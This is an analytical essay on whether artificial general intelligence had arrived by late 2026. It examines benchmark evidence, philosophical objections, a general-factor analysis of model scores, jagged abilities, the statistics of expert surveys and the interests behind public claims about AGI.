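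Landgrebe and Smith also make a testable prediction. They expect constantly renewed tests, built from material developers never had, to show that machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training. Astra had done well on ARC-AGI-3's private games, a fairly good test of this kind, five weeks before the article's date of 9 October 2026.

Landgrebe and Smith's own evidence comes mainly from older benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Comparable models scored above 70% on that test but only about 23% on a version with less exposed code. Landgrebe and Smith note that this version was also harder, which explains part of the gap. They concede that such audits "do not by themselves supply an empirical case against" the possibility of general intelligence.

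### Same answers, different processes

Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that LLMs can produce the same answers as people, but deny that this shows they have the same ability. They cite a 1964 experiment in which researchers trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people from photographs without. The pigeons then sorted new photographs correctly, yet nobody took this as a sign that they could reason flexibly about people. LLMs might likewise give intelligent answers by a process that fails in other situations.

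Chen and colleagues say that intelligence need not follow the human model, so a different process matters to their argument only if it breaks down. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors go too far when they say that similar behaviour alone provides "no insight" into this. Researchers can learn a pigeon's limits by giving it other tasks. The news experiment also found its difference by observing behaviour, since it looked at how confident the models were as well as what they concluded. The remedy is to observe more kinds of behaviour, particularly where a shortcut and real understanding would lead to different answers.

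Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models answered medical questions accurately even when key inputs were missing, which suggests that the models had not been using those inputs. Small changes to the questions also made their answers unstable. These results are better evidence of unreliability than the economic figures that Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite, such as an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% in ten years. That figure depends heavily on how quickly firms adopt AI and how much they save by using it, so it could be low even if AI were highly capable.

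Their treatment of mathematics is dated because the best examples when they wrote were isolated Erdős problems. They cited Terence Tao's view that the models were mainly searching through existing techniques and recombining them quickly. That view is harder to apply to the Riemann proof if Alpöge's account of Claude's ideas is right. Their complaint that advocates have changed the meaning of AGI also has limited force here, because Chen and colleagues state the definition they use.

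### The look-up table and the fake fruit

The philosopher Tim Maudlin challenges the use of behaviour more directly in his comment on Daily Nous. He imagines an enormous look-up table that lists a good reply to anything a person might type. A machine that simply found the right row could do any task people do through a keyboard. He says nobody would call the machine intelligent, although the people who filled in the table would have been intelligent. He concludes that intelligence cannot consist of behaviour.

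Maudlin grants that no one could build such a table. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000^50 = 10^200 possible fifty-word strings, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. But his point is conceptual, so the table only has to be imaginable.

The table is a counterexample to the definition that Story quotes, taken literally, because the machine could do the tasks and would still lack intelligence. It is a weaker objection to the inference in step 5, because a rival explanation has to be possible. A computer that fits in a building cannot store a reply to every question, so it must work out at least some of its replies. Maudlin answers that an unintelligent system with good outputs need not be bigger than the universe, and cites LLMs as proof. But this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

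Someone can accept that machines can be intelligent without accepting that the table is. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the Nature claim to functionalism, a theory of mind. In its usual form, functionalism holds that what makes something a thought is the role it plays inside a system, whatever the system is made of. A functionalist can deny that the table thinks, because finding a row involves none of the inner steps that thinking does, such as drawing one conclusion from another.

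Maudlin's argument about origins is more persuasive. In a grocery shop, you can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If you knew that many people had spent years making convincing fake fruit, and that the shop might stock it, a glance would no longer be enough. Developers trained LLMs on an enormous amount of human writing, so we should expect them to sound like intelligent people whether or not they are intelligent. An inference to the best explanation should use all the available information, so taking this training into account is not a bias against machines.

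Vannacci (2026) takes this argument further in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature. He says we need the concept of intelligence to explain what people do because we do not fully understand how their minds work. In his view, we do know how LLMs work, because engineers designed them to predict pieces of text, and this already explains their behaviour. Establishing AGI would therefore require evidence that the known mechanism cannot fully account for what a system does.

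No physical system could pass Vannacci's test once scientists understood it well enough. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists worked out everything the brain does. He also overstates what anyone knows about LLMs. Knowing that developers trained Claude to predict text does not explain how it came up with the idea of using √X lifts in the Riemann proof. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, says that "we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged".

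Maudlin's version makes no such demand, but mimicry explains some of the evidence better than the rest. It explains fluent conversation well and could explain exam answers with close precedents, but it explains a new proof poorly because there was no proof to mimic. Mimicry has therefore become a much less convincing alternative to general intelligence since February.

A better rival explanation is that developers may have produced outstanding reasoning in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, without producing anything comparable elsewhere. This would explain the new proofs about as well as general intelligence does, so the proofs, however brilliant, give little reason to favour either hypothesis. Deciding between them requires looking at what the models do outside mathematics and science.

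### Does ability in one field predict ability in others?

The blog post *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, and suggests that the answer to the Comment's title question may be yes in one sense and no in another. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. A single statistical dimension, called the general factor, accounts for much of this correlation and typically for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. This is why an employer can guess that someone with a good physics degree would probably also learn accounting quickly. The guess relies on a pattern found in people, and extending it to AI models requires checking whether they show a similar pattern.

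Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated models as the test-takers. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Developers had not run every model on every test, so 58% of the possible scores were missing. His main analysis therefore uses the 19 models with scores on the same five tests: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and GPQA Diamond.

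| Models compared | Number of models | Variation covered by the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 19 | 90% |
| The same models, with progress over time removed | 19 | 77% |
| Released March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| Released April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

If every pair of the five tests had the same correlation, r, the general factor would account for (1 + 4r)/5 of the variation. That share would range from 20% with no correlation to 100% with perfect correlation. Krakauer's average correlation of 0.71, after he removed progress over time, gives 77%.

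He had to remove that progress because newer models are better at nearly everything, which explains some of the 90%. Similarly, vocabulary would correlate with shoe size among children aged five to fifteen, because both increase with age. But 77% is still a large share, and an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found 66%. On these tests, a model that is better than others of its time at graduate-level science also tends to be better at arithmetic and programming.

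Krakauer stresses the fall from 92% to 77% between the two periods in 2023 and 2024. He thinks developers stopped building models the same way and began to specialize. That may be right, but each period includes only seven models. The average score also rose from 59% to 80%, and as models approach the maximum on a test, the differences between them shrink and become less informative. For the only four models released after September 2024, he reports signs of a second factor that separates long chains of reasoning from recall, but he says this factor is unconfirmed.

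Once he subtracts the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between tests become negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that models trade off one ability against another. Much of this negative correlation is a by-product of the subtraction. When you remove what five equally weighted scores have in common, each model's remainders have to add up to zero, so if one is positive, the others must be negative on average. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation has to be −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25 for any set of models, which is almost exactly his figure. The pairs that stay positive, such as competition mathematics with GPQA Diamond at +0.59, are more likely to reflect something real about the models.

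A general factor shows that models which do better than others at one task also tend to do better at other tasks. It doesn't show how good they are compared with people, so even a very strong factor would not show that success in science brings general intelligence. Suppose three models score 30%, 60% and 90% in mathematics, and 5%, 10% and 15% in planning a family holiday, where an ordinary adult scores 80%. The models' scores in the two tasks are perfectly correlated, but the model that is best at mathematics is still far worse than the adult at planning a holiday.

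The same reasoning counts against Krakauer's own conclusion that AI is not developing towards AGI. He expects a single factor to become more dominant as AGI approaches, but models could overtake people on every test while differing from one another in more and more ways. All five of his tests use text and have answers that are easy to check, so they cannot show how models perform on other kinds of tasks.

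### Jaggedness

Models do very well on some tasks but fail at others that people find easy, a pattern known as jaggedness. We would expect this if developers had built separate skills in fields with checkable answers. People noticed early on that the models' abilities were strange. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who asked in 2023, "if it's not human intelligence, what is the nature of their intelligence?"

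In 2026, leading models did very well on research-level mathematics but still struggled to follow an IKEA manual, and research agents could not reliably fetch genetic sequences without a special tool.

Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher, writes on Leiter Reports that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges write opinions that mention only legal rules and relevant facts, but some of their real reasons may be about economic policy, politics or other norms. A model that learns from the opinions never reads those reasons. Another commenter replies that developers could train a model to weigh such considerations. If Leiter is right, better reasoning alone would not close this gap, because the model lacks experience that nobody has written down. Much the same could be true of nursing, negotiation or running a school.

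Chen and colleagues can reply that human abilities are jagged too. They note that an octopus can control its eight arms independently, and that nobody thinks less of human intelligence because we could not. This is a good reply to anyone who demands every conceivable ability, but a poor one to the cases above, because most people can follow a furniture manual, and a definition that covers almost all human cognitive tasks should include that.

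Lists of failures also go out of date quickly. ARC-AGI-3 was one of the clearest examples of jaggedness in March 2026, but six months later it no longer was. That change supports Chen and colleagues if the games became easy because the models improved generally. It supports them less if developers trained the models to fix this particular weakness, since they would then have to find and fix every other weakness separately.

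To tell whether a model that excels at science is also generally intelligent, researchers need to give it ordinary tasks that nobody could have prepared it for and compare it with people who are also doing them for the first time. Epoch AI's office tasks come closest to this so far, and none of the models passed. But Epoch judged the models by the standard it expects of its own staff, which may be well above what an ordinary adult could manage.

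## Reading the division of expert opinion

Nobody has yet run a test of ordinary, unprepared tasks large enough to settle the question, so many people rely on expert opinion. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, and 22.3% said that it already exists. Newspapers could use that result to report either that a fifth of AI scientists say AGI is here or that most don't. How informative either headline would be depends on who answered, how Cybernews found them and what they took AGI to mean.

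### The Cybernews poll

Cybernews ran the poll online from 1 to 9 October, about a month after Astra's release. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including preprints. About 44% came from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

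The 22.3% who said that such a system exists amount to 23 people. If Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random from all AI researchers, the standard error would be:

√(0.223 × 0.777 / 103) ≈ 0.041, or 4.1 percentage points

Two standard errors on either side of the estimate gives a range of about 14% to 31%. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 15% to 31%. So even if the sample were perfectly random, the share of researchers who hold this view could plausibly be anywhere from about one in seven to nearly one in three.

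Online polls are rarely random samples, though, and neither Playtech nor Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, which also covers the poll, explains how Cybernews recruited people or how many it invited. This could matter more than the small sample. Suppose only 10% of researchers believe that AGI exists, but they are three times as likely as their colleagues to answer a poll about it. The poll would then show:

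(0.10 × 3) / (0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.25, or 25%

If sceptics were keener to respond, the poll would understate belief in AGI instead. The margin of error does not account for either bias, and polling more people in the same way would not correct it.

Some of the answers also seem inconsistent. Cybernews asked whether present methods are enough to reach AGI. Of the respondents, 52.4% said that a fundamental breakthrough is necessary, 26.2% said that present methods might be enough, and 19.4%, or 20 people, said that they are enough. But 23 people had said that AGI already exists, presumably built with present methods, so at least three of them must have given a different answer to the question about methods. Perhaps they had a fuller kind of AGI in mind by then, which would mean that some respondents changed definitions within a single questionnaire.

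The poll closed six weeks before Alpöge announced the Riemann proof. VentureBeat reports that the proof and claimed advances in quantum gravity and computational complexity theory all came within ten days in November. Some respondents might answer differently now.

### What other surveys asked

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024 (Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

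With 1,580 respondents, random error on any percentage is at most about 2.5 points, but nine in ten of the people invited did not take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the previous round of 2,778 researchers and checked whether some groups were more likely to respond than others. Such checks can only compare traits the organizers know about. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Mitchell, a researcher who ignored her invitation to an earlier round. She suspected that these surveys attract junior people, who get less email, and people keen to have their voices heard.

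AI Impacts also believes that its sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues. Those researchers know the unreleased models best and have the largest financial stake in them, so having too few of them makes the sample less informed but also less biased.

Two surveys from 2025 are useful mainly as history. In March, Fortune (2025) reported on a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to The Decoder, the survey accompanied a study in which 24 experienced researchers found that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked a human-like memory for events. A month later, Tech Brew (2025) covered a survey of researchers about whether AGI was inevitable, but not about when it would arrive.

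| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI, published March 2025, 475 respondents | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | More than three-quarters said it was unlikely |
| The survey in Tech Brew, April 2025 | Will AI research inevitably lead to AGI? | 51% yes, 24% no |
| AI Impacts, answered December 2024 | When will there be even odds that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2042 |
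| AI Impacts, same survey | When will there be even odds that machines can take over every occupation? | 2098 |
| Cybernews, October 2026, 103 respondents | When will AGI at the level of a well-trained person exist? | 22.3% already, 24.3% within two years, 19.4% in three to five years |

### Why the numbers do not share a scale

The gap of about a dozen years between the Cybernews and AI Impacts dates could come entirely from the surveys' different definitions and respondents, so this table doesn't establish that experts now expect AGI sooner. About 66% of the Cybernews respondents thought that AGI exists or will within five years, so the middle respondent expected it in three to five years, or around 2030. The AI Impacts date is 2042. But AI Impacts got answers 56 years apart in one survey by asking about occupations instead of tasks, and the gap had been even wider in the round before.

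AI Impacts also set a much stricter standard than Cybernews. It required machines to outperform people at every task and at a lower price, so a system that outperformed everyone but cost millions of dollars per problem would not qualify. Someone could therefore consistently tell Cybernews that AGI already exists and tell AI Impacts that machines won't meet its standard until 2042.

The doubts about present methods are also hard to compare, because the surveys asked different questions. AAAI asked what scaling would probably achieve, while Cybernews asked whether AGI needs a breakthrough and let people answer that present methods might be enough. The figures, over three-quarters of researchers in 2025 and about half in 2026, therefore don't show that doubt fell. The two results from 2025 are consistent, since a researcher can believe both that AGI is inevitable and that it will require a new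 method.

Showing that opinion has moved requires asking similar people the same question at different times. AI Impacts comes closest to doing this. Its respondents gave even odds by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2042 in the 2024 survey, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Researchers' expectations have clearly changed a great deal, but a forecast from 2024 can't show whether AGI exists in late 2026.

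A survey can also only collect opinions that people have formed. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, reports that only about 70% of people at the biggest AI conference seemed to know what AGI stands for. Someone who publishes on faster training methods, for example, may not have thought about how to measure general intelligence.

### Positions sorted by reason

Experts' public arguments are easier to assess than percentages because they include reasons. Grouping the experts by their reasons also produces different groups from grouping them by whether they think AGI has arrived.

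Chen and colleagues, the four San Diego academics, say that AGI is here because they compare models with an individual person, who also has gaps. Brockman and Huang reached the same verdict in September without giving a standard. In the February 2026 blog post *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, Karthik Duraisamy accepts most of what Chen and colleagues say about the models but prefers the name "AjoGI". The "j" stands for jagged and the "o" for operational, because he judges models by what they do. He had long called AGI a distraction and now admits he was wrong.

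Duraisamy thinks AGI without the extra letters "isn't far away", so in his view it hasn't arrived yet, whereas Chen and colleagues think it has. They would probably still agree on what a given model can and can't do.

In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AGI was two to three years away, in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years, so the latest date in his range moved about six years earlier in ten months. His fullest list of what is missing dates from April, before the new forecast. He named continual learning, memory, better reasoning and consistency, since models that solve hard mathematics can still make elementary mistakes in logic.

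This list overlaps heavily with the gaps the AAAI panel found in 2025. But most of the researchers AAAI surveyed thought current approaches would probably not reach AGI, while Hassabis expects it within three years. They seem to agree on what today's systems lack but disagree about how hard it will be to add. The Riemann proof and ARC-AGI-3 have since weakened the complaint about reasoning more than the one about memory.

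Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun doubt the method itself. LeCun last commented in November, when he made his remark about teenage drivers. Marcus argued in an October 2025 lecture, posted in March 2026, that the mind has many parts that work in different ways and that LLMs imitate only one of them. R&D World reports that he would prefer hybrid systems, built from several kinds of component, and thinks AGI may be the wrong goal for now. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of molecules.

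Marcus also argued that the gains from scaling had begun to shrink, and cited the disappointing launch of GPT-5. That argument looks much weaker after Astra. His case for hybrids has held up better, and the recent successes might support it. Duraisamy points out that current products add planning, memory, code and checks to the model, and that some of the largest improvements come from these additions. A model that writes proofs for Lean to check is already a hybrid of a kind. Whether it is the kind of system Marcus rejects or the kind he recommends depends on how "LLM" is defined.

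Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales compares Astra with the whole range of human thinking, so he rejects the claim that it is artificial general intelligence. He told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, calls AGI "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem." She does not believe that Astra has achieved it, because no definition or measure is stable enough to judge by. Her reason supports a slightly different conclusion, that nobody can say whether Astra is AGI or not.

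### Does declaring arrival play AGI down?

Todd calls claims that AGI has arrived "rhetorically deflationary" because they can make AGI seem less important, even though they sound like hype. AI that helps people with part of their work is a tool, and economies have absorbed powerful tools before without growing much faster. AI that could do almost everything a person can would be more like a huge number of extra workers, including scientists, and could bring explosive growth or leave people with little control over their future. If the public hears that AGI is here and sees life go on as usual, people may conclude that AGI was never a big deal and fail to prepare for AI that can do almost everything a person can.

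The risk of complacency is a good reason to be careful with the term "AGI", but it has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Todd's argument also assumes that AGI means something powerful enough to transform the economy. Chen and colleagues use a lower standard, under which AGI could exist for years without transforming the economy, so an ordinary-looking economy is no evidence against their claim.

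Todd's own verdict, that AGI had not arrived, needs updating because he wrote before Astra's release. He listed things that models did worse than almost anyone, such as organizing a contractor to decorate a bathroom, running a vending machine when a customer tries to cheat them, and knowing how confident to be in an answer. Astra is better at operating a computer than the models he considered, but someone would have to test it on the rest of his list.

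His practical suggestion has held up better. He would replace the word AGI wherever possible with milestones such as AI that can do all of a company's software engineering or AI research. People could still argue about whether a company had reached one of these milestones, but they would be arguing about something observable.

### Which disagreements could new evidence settle?

One way to tell a factual dispute from a verbal one is to imagine that both sides had a complete record of how a model performs on every task. If they would still disagree, they disagree about the definition.

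| Dispute | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Does Astra fail at things an eight-year-old can do? | Trying tasks that someone chose in advance |
| Can a model keep what it learns in use? | Teaching it something new and testing it a month later |
| Do its failures come from the model or from the software around it? | Running one model in several harnesses |
| Can present methods produce AGI? | Success under an agreed definition; continued failure might only mean that developers need more time |
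| Does very uneven ability count as AGI? | A definition |
| Must AGI match an ordinary adult or a skilled specialist? | A definition |
| Does AGI include physical tasks? | A definition |

The third dispute has already shifted. Todd considered the argument that models had enough raw intelligence and lacked only the right software around them, but he thought some of the gaps were in the models' own skills. Astra, however, scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 once it had OpenAI's memory features, which suggests that at least one apparent gap in skill was largely a gap in software. Live Science reports a related charge from independent researchers, that Astra's record scores rely on heavily optimized prompts. This seems too strong for ARC-AGI-3, since Astra also has a large lead on the standard harness.

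Experts can agree on a fact and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Suppose Walsh found a task that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, such as tying a shoelace or following a playground game. Brockman could accept the result and keep his view, because he said in the spring that AGI would still be jagged. He expected only a "floor", meaning that AI could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

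Brockman's floor would be a useful standard if he committed to it. Researchers could draw a random sample of the tasks people do on computers at work and at home, and see how many of them Astra can complete.

### Who gains from each answer?

Companies have obvious reasons to talk about AGI. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Fortune that businesses had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He thinks even their warnings about danger can help draw attention. Hassabis has acknowledged that he sometimes uses urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously.

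Commercial interest doesn't always favour saying that AGI has arrived. Google competes with OpenAI, so Hassabis has little to gain from agreeing that a rival's model reached AGI first. Altman benefits from excitement about Astra, but also from playing down the term "AGI", which could tie OpenAI to its Charter.

Critics have interests too. Marcus has predicted for more than two decades that this kind of AI would hit its limits, so conceding would damage his reputation somewhat and perhaps lose him his bet with Brundage. He also built an AI company and sold it to Uber, so he is not simply an outsider to the industry. The ARC Prize Foundation and the AGI Society might lose some of their purpose if everyone agreed that AGI had arrived. Academics who answer surveys may find it easier to get grants for an unsolved problem.

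None of this shows that anybody is wrong, but it affects how much you can learn from a bare assertion. That depends on how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that AGI exists, which is odds of 0.25, and an executive announces that it does. He would say so with a probability of 90% if it were true and 60% if it were false. His announcement then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which gives 0.375, or a probability of about 27%. If a speaker with no stake were just as likely to say so when it was true, but only 10% likely when it was false, the odds would rise ninefold, to a probability of about 69%. You also learn little from a critic who would deny that AGI exists regardless of the evidence.

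A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to discount it only where you have to take the speaker's word for it. Anthropic gained a great deal from the Riemann proof, but outsiders could run the proof through their own checkers, so the company's motives hardly matter in judging whether the proof is correct. They matter more in judging Alpöge's account of which ideas came from Claude.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight for the same reason. Examples are OpenAI's figures on how often people stepped in to help its agents, and ARC Prize's Astra results, which disproved its own prediction about human efficiency.
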